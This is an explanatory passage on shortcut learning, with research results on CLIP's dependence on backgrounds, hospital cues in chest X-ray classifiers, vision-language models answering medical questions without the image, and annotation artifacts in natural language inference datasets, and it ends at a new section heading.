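### Whether newer models depend on backgrounds less

These networks learned from thousands of pictures, or at most about a million. CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from hundreds of millions of pictures on the web by matching each with its caption. Without further training, it can classify a picture by finding which of several phrases, such as "a photo of a flamingo", fits best.

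Training on broader data did not remove the link between birds and water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* reports a 2022 test of CLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset the model had not been trained on. CLIP recognised 88.3 percent of waterbirds on water and 70.1 percent of those on land. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) describes a test in which CLIP had to tell spiders from crabs. It correctly identified only 42 percent of the spiders on a beach, less than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

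Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, tested CLIP on real photographs instead of pasted ones. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, has 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal, each on a background where one CLIP model did well or on another where it did badly. That model recognised 97.6 percent of polar bears on snow and 70.9 percent on grass. The researchers then tested other versions of CLIP. Here are six of the 21 results, in percent:

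| Model size | Training pictures | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 400 million | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| Base | 2 billion | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| Base | 2 billion, carefully filtered | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |
| Large | 2 billion | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| Large | 1 billion, carefully filtered | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |
| Largest | 2 billion | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |

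Training on five times as many pictures reduced the base model's drop by less than a point. Filtering the pictures and enlarging the model helped much more, though every version still did worse on the hard backgrounds. Some of the drop may have other causes, because animals often look different in different places. For example, a vulture spreads its wings in the sky but usually not in a tree.

Networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy than CLIP on these photographs. This suggests that models learn different expectations from different collections of pictures, but it does not show that the ImageNet networks are more robust in general, since Wang and colleagues chose the animals and backgrounds based on CLIP's failures. Models' expectations also appear to overlap considerably. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compared how much misleading cues affected each class and found a similar pattern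 across models, with an average correlation of 0.69.

The evidence on model size is mixed. *From What to How* (2025) also reports that larger versions of CLIP cope better with misleading cues. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis and Kompatsiaris, 2026) compared 194 models that link pictures and text. The correlation between a model's size and its performance was 0.68 on ImageNet, 0.48 on a test with one misleading cue and only 0.05 on a test with several at once. The size and quality of the training data predicted performance more consistently. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues compared models of different sizes trained on the same pictures, whereas Sarridis and Kompatsiaris combined models trained on 24 different datasets.

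Most tests treat a background as either fitting or unfitting. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) varied the mismatch gradually. They pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object, and ranked the pairings by how much the pasted object's class differed from the removed object's. They measured this difference by comparing the two classes' lists of weights in the last layers of ten trained networks.

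Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the mismatch grew in all 35 models they tested, including CLIP. The drop from the best-matched to the worst-matched pairings was 9 to 19 points. When they ranked the pairings by the meanings of the class names instead, the results no longer followed this pattern. How misleading a background was therefore depended on how similar the classes were as measured by the networks, not on how similar their names were in meaning. This gives some support to the different-similarity reading. But people's judgements of which things look alike also differ from similarity in meaning, and the researchers did not compare the networks' ranking with those judgements.

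Vision-language models that answer questions make a further kind of error, reporting objects that are absent. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, had GPT-4 list things that often appear with an object, such as a road with a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranked photographs by whether they contained those things, and the researchers asked five models whether they saw the object. These are the results for 80 or so everyday objects, in percent:

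| Model | Object found, usual context | Object found, context missing | False sightings, usual context | False sightings, context missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Hosseini and colleagues reported the cue with the largest effect for each model and object. The figures therefore overstate the effect of an average cue and cannot be used to rank the models. The newest of the five models, Qwen3.5, from February 2026, is small, so the results do not show how the strongest current systems would perform.

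Telling LLaVA to concentrate on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds did not solve the problem. The model found more of the objects that appeared outside their usual context, but the rate at which it reported absent objects in their usual context rose from 12.5 to 24.6 percent. It seems to have become more likely to answer yes in general.

Removing the background before classification improves accuracy. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a separate program to cut out each object, and accuracy rose on all their test sets, in some cases to 100 percent. But it is hard to tell which object the question is about, and one version of their method used the correct label to choose it.

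Scale and better data have thus reduced the dependence on backgrounds without ending it. Simply collecting more pictures from the web has done least.

### When the background is good evidence

A classifier that ignored backgrounds altogether would be throwing away information. In the Waterbirds training set, about 3,500 of the birds on land are landbirds and 56 are waterbirds, so a forest background alone favours "landbird" by about 62 to 1. Suppose a blurred bird has an appearance that is ten times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues did not match particular birds to particular backgrounds within each type, so the two pieces of evidence can simply be combined:

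62 to 1 for "landbird" × 1 to 10 = about 6 to 1 for "landbird"

The best answer is still "landbird". A classifier should change its answer only if the appearance is more than 62 times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. Even an ideal classifier would therefore get some waterbirds on land wrong if new pictures came from the same mix. This also explains why the network trained to protect its worst group had lower average accuracy than the ordinary one, 93.7 percent against 97.3. Which network is better depends on where people intend to use it.

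People also use backgrounds to recognize objects. In 1975 the psychologist Stephen Palmer showed people a scene, such as a kitchen, and then briefly flashed an object. They identified about 80 percent of the objects that belonged in the scene, such as a loaf of bread, but about 40 percent of those that did not, such as a mailbox. Without a scene, their accuracy was in between. Jodi Davenport and Mary Potter reported a smaller effect in 2004, using photographs shown for 80 milliseconds. People named roughly four fifths of the objects on fitting backgrounds and two thirds of those on unfitting ones.

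The loss in the second experiment is about as large as the 14-point loss for Xiao and colleagues' ResNet-50, but the conditions were very different. The people had a fraction of a second and had to come up with a name, while the network processed a sharp picture in full and had only nine answers to choose from. Xiao and colleagues infer that networks depend on backgrounds more than people do, because most ImageNet photographs show an object that people can recognise. They report no measurements of people to confirm this.

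It is also unclear whether context changes what people see or only what they guess. In 1998 Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson had people choose between two objects that were equally likely in the scene, so knowing the scene could not help them guess. People then recognized objects that fitted the scene no better than objects that did not.

Something similar may happen in networks. Bersch and colleagues found that when a vision transformer gave a wrong answer, many patches of the picture sometimes still pointed to the right object. When they used those patches to reconsider the network's leading candidates, its accuracy rose by up to 5.7 points. In these cases the network had detected the object, but the background had too much influence on the final answer.

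People can also look for better evidence when they are unsure. Biologists who label camera-trap pictures often cannot identify a blurred animal from one frame, so they find a clearer frame in the same sequence and trace the animal's movement back to the blurred one. Beery and colleagues' classifier labeled each frame separately. When the researchers used its most confident prediction from each sequence, errors on whole pictures at new locations fell from 41.0 to 34.5 percent, still almost twice the rate at familiar locations.

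## Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Anyone can see the forest behind a bird. The surroundings that give away the label of a medical image are harder to notice, because they include the scanner's settings, the patient's position and small markers in the corners. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, asked whether a network trained to detect pneumonia at one hospital would work at another. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems:

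| Hospital system | X-rays | With pneumonia | Average age of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% | 47 |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% | 63 |
| Indiana University | 3,807 | 1.0% | 50 |

Zech and colleagues think the rates differ so much partly because the patients did. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff bring to patients too unstable to move, whereas all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's X-rays were also labeled by a program that read the radiologists' reports and recorded pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two collections used. The sicker patients and the looser rule both made an X-ray from Mount Sinai more likely to be labeled "pneumonia".

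The researchers took a convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They trained it further on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept a fifth of the patients at each of these hospitals for testing. They used Indiana's X-rays only as an out-of-distribution test.

### Ranking patients without looking at a lung

The network gives every X-ray a score for pneumonia. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia has a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The measure is popular in medicine because it does not depend on where doctors set the cut-off for a positive result.

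These are the AUCs for each combination of training and test hospitals:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test but no more than 0.805 on either hospital alone. This is possible because the combined score also depends on comparisons between patients from different hospitals, which can be easy for reasons unrelated to the lungs.

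To see how easy, consider a rule that ignores the X-ray and gives every patient a score equal to their hospital's pneumonia rate. The test set has 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At the rates above, about 2,869 of the Mount Sinai images show pneumonia and 5,519 do not, while at NIH the numbers are 265 and 21,797. Calling the patients "sick" or "healthy" according to that label, there are four kinds of pair:

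| Sick patient at | Healthy patient at | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 2,869 × 21,797 = 62.5 million | sick patient |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 2,869 × 5,519 = 15.8 million | tie |
| NIH | NIH | 265 × 21,797 = 5.8 million | tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 265 × 5,519 = 1.5 million | healthy patient |

That makes 85.6 million pairs. The sick patient wins 62.5 million of them and ties in 21.6 million, so

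AUC = (62.5 + ½ × 21.6) / 85.6 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues applied this rule to the real test set, and it scored 0.861. That is higher than any of the networks scored within a single hospital, even though the rule cannot distinguish between patients at the same hospital.

The AUCs within each hospital imply that the network trained on both hospitals' images correctly ranked about 17.0 million of the 21.6 million same-hospital pairs, or 79 percent. To reach its overall AUC of 0.931, it must have correctly ranked about 62.7 million of the 64.0 million pairs from different hospitals, or 98 percent. By the same arithmetic, the network trained only on NIH images correctly ranked 79 percent of the pairs from different hospitals, and the one trained only on Mount Sinai images 89 percent. Neither of those two could have learned that one hospital had far more pneumonia than the other. Training on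 both barely changed how well the network ranked patients within a hospital, and nearly all of the improvement came from ranking Mount Sinai's patients above NIH's.

The network's score therefore fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana because identifying which hospital an X-ray came from no longer helped it. It did not read Indiana's X-rays worse than Mount Sinai's. Its score in Indiana was the highest of the three networks', though Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. A hospital that bought the network because of its 0.931 score would still get worse performance than it expected.

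### Metal tokens and portable scanners

A network can use the hospital as a cue only if it can recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this. It correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (more than 99.9 percent of each), and for about 95.6 percent of the Indiana images.

One clue to an X-ray's hospital was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Its style and position differ between hospitals. The researchers made activation maps, which divide an X-ray into a grid of 7 by 7 regions and show how strongly each one points to a particular hospital. The corners and the tokens stood out on maps of NIH images. But on average 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95 percent certainty, so covering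 the token would not have hidden the hospital. Differences in how hospitals take, process and compress X-rays may leave traces throughout the image.

These maps come from the network that named hospitals, so they show that a network could use the token, but not that the pneumonia network did. The regions are also less separate than they appear in the grid, because each point in the last layer of such a network draws on a wide area of the original image. Even a map that highlights the right organ can mislead. *Mask of Truth*, a study that covered up different parts of medical images, found that networks could use irrelevant parts, and warns that a network may concentrate on the correct region of an eye photograph and still use the wrong feature in it.

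Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The researchers worked out why only afterwards, by looking through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed and with distinctive text. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent) than in the emergency department (32.8 percent).

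However, a cue that is easy to recognise may barely help to predict pneumonia. Over 90 percent of these portable X-rays came from the wards, so nearly all patients were there, whether or not they had pneumonia. Ranking patients by department alone would give an AUC of only about 0.51. The hospital was a far better cue than the department because the two hospitals had very different pneumonia rates.

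### Changing only the difference between hospitals

Zech and colleagues tested this explanation directly. They put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 percent. Only the way they divided the cases between the hospitals changed. They then trained a network on each set. The fourth column below gives the AUC that the hospital alone would produce, assuming that the test images had the same rates:

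| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Network's AUC, both hospitals | Hospital alone | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.76 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.71 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.50 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.71 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.76 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network scored on its own hospitals. It scored best on Indiana when the hospital did not predict pneumonia, and only then were its two scores about equal. The differences between the Indiana scores are uncertain, again because of the 39 cases, but the rise in the scores on its own hospitals is clear.

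This is some of the best evidence for the flawed-data reading. The hospitals' images presumably differed as much in the balanced set as before, so a network could still have sorted them by hospital. Once sorting them no longer lowered the loss, the network's advantage on its own hospitals disappeared. The experiment does not show what the balanced network used instead, and an AUC of 0.73 is compatible with the use of other unintended cues.

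### COVID-19 detectors and the tank story

Mount Sinai and NIH each had both sick and healthy patients, but many of the networks built in 2020 to detect COVID-19 learned from positive X-rays that all came from one source and negative ones that all came from another. The photographs in the tank story were divided in the same way. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt networks of this kind. Their negative images were the 112,120 from NIH. Their 408 positive images came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and images from websites. Some of these images had arrows drawn on them.

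For a fairer comparison, DeGrave and colleagues made a second dataset in which the positive and negative images all came from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. They report AUCs of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset, and of 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. Since guessing scores 0.5, the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. This happened even with training on the Spanish data. Its negative images came from one hospital and its positive images from several, at different times, so a network could still use an image's source to predict its label.

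Simpler networks did no better, so the main network's size probably did not cause the gap. The researchers also checked whether the positive images from Spain were harder to classify, since some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. The gap remained when they counted only the patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

Saliency maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the image edges, the diaphragm and the markers for left and right. To test the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost exactly one half for the negative patient. For the positive patient it fell only from over 99.9 to about 98.8 percent, so the marker was not the only cue. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. In another image,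 moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, multiplied the odds of COVID-19 several hundred times, although the network still classified the image as negative.

The networks may also have learned something about the disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained an image generator to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones. The generator changed the markers and borders, but it also changed how cloudy the lungs were, which is what a radiologist would look for.

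A network that does well at a new hospital may still be using a shortcut, if the same cue works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at both old and new hospitals. Either cue could correlate with COVID-19 at both. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease, though they did not measure how much of the half that remained at new hospitals came from such cues.

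DeGrave gave age as an example of a shortcut in an interview with the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school. A network might detect from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and rate COVID-19 as more likely. DeGrave called this shortcut "not wrong per se", but said that a doctor would not expect it and could not see it. A doctor who already knows the patient's age might also count it twice, once directly and once through the network's output.

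### Beer, beans and knees

If a network can recognise where an image was taken, it can predict anything that differs between places. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes an extreme example, a 2024 study by Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling. They trained networks on knee X-rays from a large American study of arthritis to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks were surprisingly accurate, even though nobody thinks that eating beans visibly changes the knee.

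The network probably relies on where and how the X-ray was taken. A related paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), reports that a network could identify the clinical centre where a knee X-ray was taken with over 95 percent accuracy, and that patients' characteristics and outcomes differed significantly between centres. If people near one centre eat more refried beans, a network that recognises the centre can predict who eats them better than chance.

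Hill and colleagues tried to remove such cues and had little success. Hill said that when they stopped a network from learning one of them, it would "instead learn another it previously ignored", and that networks could even learn the year of the X-ray. This seems to fit the different-similarity reading, in which correcting the data only leads to another unintended cue, but the task was a special case. If the knee contains no sign of a person's diet, there is no intended solution to learn, so every cue that lowers the loss is unintended. A better test would be to remove the same cues while training the network to detect something that knee X-rays do show, such as arthritis.

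### A cue that doctors cannot name

Networks can also find information in X-rays that doctors did not know was there and that, unlike metal tokens and scanner settings, remains predictive at hospitals with different practices. In the best-known example, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible to tell from an X-ray. On chest X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, the networks' AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 for Asian, Black and White patients.

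Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find the cue by testing one explanation after another:

| Possible explanation | What they tried | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | up to 0.61 |
| Several at once | Combine age, sex, disease and build | up to 0.65 |
| Denser bones | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94 to 0.96 |

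The first three sets of facts predict race too poorly to explain the networks' success, and removing the bright bone made little difference. The networks also did well on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, so they were probably not recognising the scanner.

The information was spread across the image. The networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with all of it. When the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, the networks still succeeded on images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays. They also succeeded on coarse images, and some information remained at a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature that explained the result.

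However, when they trained a network on data in which diseases were equally common in each group, its AUC was 0.75, far above guessing but well below the usual scores. Disease may matter more than the diagnoses alone suggest, although a change in the amount of training data could also have lowered the score.

Other kinds of image may give different results. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, even at other institutions, but that their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The evidence suggested that the networks were inferring race from known confounders. An ultrasound of the heart shows different tissue from a chest X-ray, so both findings may be right, but the ultrasound result is a reason not to assume that every successful prediction of race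 relies on a previously unknown feature of the body. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social and legal category, and the cue might be a mixture of many small differences in bodies, lives and medical care.

Even so, this comes closer than the metal token to what the Dreyfuses had in mind. The networks group X-rays by a regularity that people do not see and that holds at hospitals they were not trained on. Researchers have also found that ordinary photographs contain patterns people do not see. Using this cue is not a shortcut for a network trained to predict recorded race, because that is its task. But a network trained to find disease could use race as a stand-in for how often doctors had diagnosed the disease in each group, and earlier studies had found that chest X-ray networks were more likely to miss illness in Black patients than in White ones. Gichoya and colleagues suspect a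 connection, but their experiments do not show that disease networks use the cue.

Some cues are familiar to doctors and also work at other hospitals. When air collapses a lung, doctors often insert a chest drain to let it out, and the tube is easy to see on an X-ray. A network can learn that a drain means a collapsed lung, which will be true in most hospitals. But doctors have already diagnosed the patients who have drains. Zech and colleagues point out that in an emergency department such a network might miss the patients who still need treatment. An out-of-distribution test at another hospital would not reveal the problem unless it separated patients with drains from those without.

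Drains remain a problem in newer models. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a comparison of six models that link X-rays with text, all of which did better on X-rays with drains. It also fits simple classifiers at 17 points inside the image network of one of them, MedCLIP, and finds signs of shortcut learning at different depths. *RoentMod* lists three well-established sources of shortcuts in medical imaging: medical devices, differences between institutions, and characteristics such as age and sex.

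### Models that can answer without the image

Vision-language models can also work out the answer from the question alone. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on quiz questions from medical journals. They picked 175 five-option questions that doctors agreed were impossible to answer without the picture. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, answered 66.3 percent correctly with the picture and 37.7 percent without it. Guessing would give 20 percent. GPT-4o scored only 3.4 percent without pictures because it usually declined to answer, as a careful doctor would.

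The models may have seen some of these questions during training, since many are online. But a model that had memorised the answers should still recognise them next to different wrong options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without pictures fell to 20 percent. At least part of the cue therefore seems to have come from how the original options related to each other. With the picture, the same change raised its score to 90.9 percent, so the model did use pictures when it had them.

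Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested image use more directly. They asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a particular finding was present. They then kept the question and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. If the new patient has the same finding, a correct answer should stay the same, and if the new patient does not, it should change. Here are the results for seven of the systems, in percent:

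| System | Correct answers changed, same finding | Correct answers changed, opposite finding | Accuracy, original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (images only) | 17.7 | 59.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 65.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 58.2 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no images) | 0 | 0 | 55.3 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0 | 0 | 47.9 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 46.6 |

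RAD-DINO answered only the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, so its accuracy is not strictly comparable with that of the other models. LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered yes to every question regardless of the image. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed. Both LLaVA-Med and Mistral were less accurate than a model that received no image, and less accurate than always answering no, which scores 52.0 percent.

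The first four systems in the table do use the image, but they kept around half of their originally correct answers when the X-ray was replaced with one showing the opposite. This is mostly because they read X-rays poorly in general. They judged the replacement images about as accurately as the originals, so many of their mistakes would have occurred with any image.

The choice of questions can hide all of this. One part of the collection contained only X-rays in which the finding was present. The model without images scored 91.8 percent on that part, higher than Gemma, because it nearly always answered yes. A high score there therefore doesn't show whether a system used the image of the patient's lungs at all. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86 and 82 percent, and the systems scored between 50 and 73. The eight systems all have openly available weights and several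 are small, so the strongest commercial models may well do better.

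## Annotation artifacts in language data

A model that answers questions about an X-ray without seeing it must be getting its answers from the wording. Language researchers had met this problem years earlier in natural language inference, where a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it could be either. Because the label describes a relation between the two sentences, a classifier should need both to predict it.

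### Three sentences for every caption

For SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus of 2015, Samuel Bowman and colleagues showed paid online workers the caption of a photograph. The workers had to write one new sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MultiNLI, a later dataset, took its premises from many kinds of writing but got its hypotheses in the same way. One SNLI caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. It came with these hypotheses:

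| What the worker had to write | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Something definitely true (entailment) | There are at least three people on a loading dock. |
| Something that might be true (neutral) | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. |
| Something definitely false (contradiction) | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. |

Each premise appears with all three labels, so the premise alone does not help predict the answer. The hypothesis may help, because people who have to write many sentences tend to rely on habits. An annotation artifact is a pattern that comes from how a dataset was written or labelled and that reveals the label.

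### Guessing the label from one sentence

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only counts of single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0 percent of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, while always choosing the most common label would score 34.3 percent. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9 and 52.3 percent, against about 35 percent for the most common label.

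To find the telltale words, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word and label:

PMI = log [ P(word and label) / ( P(word) × P(label) ) ]

If the three labels are equally common, a word that occurs equally often with each has a PMI of log 1, or 0. A word that occurs only in contradictions has a PMI of log 3, or about 1.1. The researchers added 100 to every count so that words with only a handful of occurrences would not top the list. Many of the words that did come out on top suggest how the workers went about their task:

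| Label | Telltale words | Probable habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, at least | Replace a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite, because | Add a detail, a reason or a purpose |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, sleeping, cat | Deny the premise, or describe something incompatible with it |

"Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" is probably common because so many of the photographs show dogs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction. But even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the classifier must have combined many clues.

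Length is another clue. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Workers seem to have written many entailments by just deleting words from the premise. In 8.8 percent of entailments, every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the other pairs.

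Part of the pattern may come from the instructions given to the workers. The sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The first answer contains two of the words that often signal entailment and leaves out the number of dogs, and the second adds a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues think this example primed the workers, though they had no comparison group that hadn't seen it.

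They then divided the SNLI test set into easy items, which the word-counting classifier had got right, and hard items, which it had got wrong. The best of three existing networks that read both sentences scored 93.4 percent on the easy items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such networks rely heavily on artifacts. However, a network that used only the classifier's clues would have got every hard item wrong, so this one must have made considerable use of the premise. The hard items may also be harder for other reasons, and any mislabeled items would tend to be among them. The 20-point gap is therefore only a rough measure of how much the network relied on artifacts.

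Deleting the easy items would not solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would create a new artifact, because the word would then occur mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses. A model can also learn something true from many of the easy items, such as that a dog is an animal. The fault lies only in how often each kind of example occurs, since each example is correct on its own.

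The data is clearly flawed here. A learner doesn't need an unusual sense of similarity to notice that denials tend to be contradictions, and the pattern exists only because people put it in the data.

### Who paid whom

A network that reads both sentences can still use a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for three of them with a dataset called HANS. Each is a rule for accepting a hypothesis as true, and each is a special case of the one above it:

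| Rule | Premise | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap: accept any sentence made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence: accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent: accept any complete phrase or clause in the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

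MultiNLI's training data favors these rules. Of its 392,702 pairs, 2,158 support the word-overlap rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule is right in 89 percent of the cases it covers. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A network can handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

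McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 pairs from 30 sentence patterns. In half of the patterns the rules give the right answer, and in the other half they give the wrong one. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either order, so that a network could not rule out a hypothesis just because it was implausible. They tested four networks trained on MultiNLI. One was BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large body of text. When the rules gave the right answer, every network scored at least 93 percent. The last three columns show how they did when the rules gave the wrong answer, where guessing would score 50 percent:

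| Network | What it receives | MultiNLI test | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | words without their order | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | words in order | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | words grouped by grammar | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | words in order | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT scored 0 percent on sentence pairs that swap subject and object. It always accepted, for example, that "The judge called the lawyer" implies "The lawyer called the judge". However, identically trained copies of BERT can perform quite differently on such sentences.

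People also found HANS hard, but they made different mistakes from the network. The 95 online workers whose answers the researchers kept were right 76 percent of the time, and three linguists 97 percent. The workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was entailment (75 percent) or not (77 percent), so they were probably not following the three rules. However, they already had years of experience with English, so the comparison does not show how people would do if they had learned only from the network's examples.

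### Grammar or more reading

SPINN was trained on the same sentence pairs as DA and ESIM, but it also received a diagram of each sentence's grammar from a separate program. It did better than both on the tests of the subsequence and constituent rules. McCoy and colleagues infer that MultiNLI contains some evidence against the rules and that SPINN's structure let it use that evidence.

The effect was small, though. SPINN still got 89 percent of the misleading constituent pairs wrong. It also scored lowest on the constituent pairs where acceptance was correct, so some of its advantage may have come from accepting fewer hypotheses in general. The result gives modest support to the weaker form of the Dreyfuses' claim, that a learner with more of our structure generalises more as we do. But grammar diagrams are a linguist's description of language, and nobody knows how closely they match what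 the brain does.

BERT received no sentence diagrams and did best on the word-overlap examples. McCoy and colleagues cite a study by Yoav Goldberg in which BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subject from object. BERT therefore probably had the information it needed, but training on MultiNLI had not taught it to use that information for inference. Similarly, AlexNet's inner layers encoded the outline of the cat, but the outline had little effect on its answers.

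Pretraining on more text seems to help more than adding grammatical information. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was pretrained on much more text. On HANS as a whole, BERT averaged 52.4 percent and RoBERTa 74.5 percent. Both models were trained on the same inference examples, so the difference must come from what they learned in pretraining.

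### What counterexamples teach

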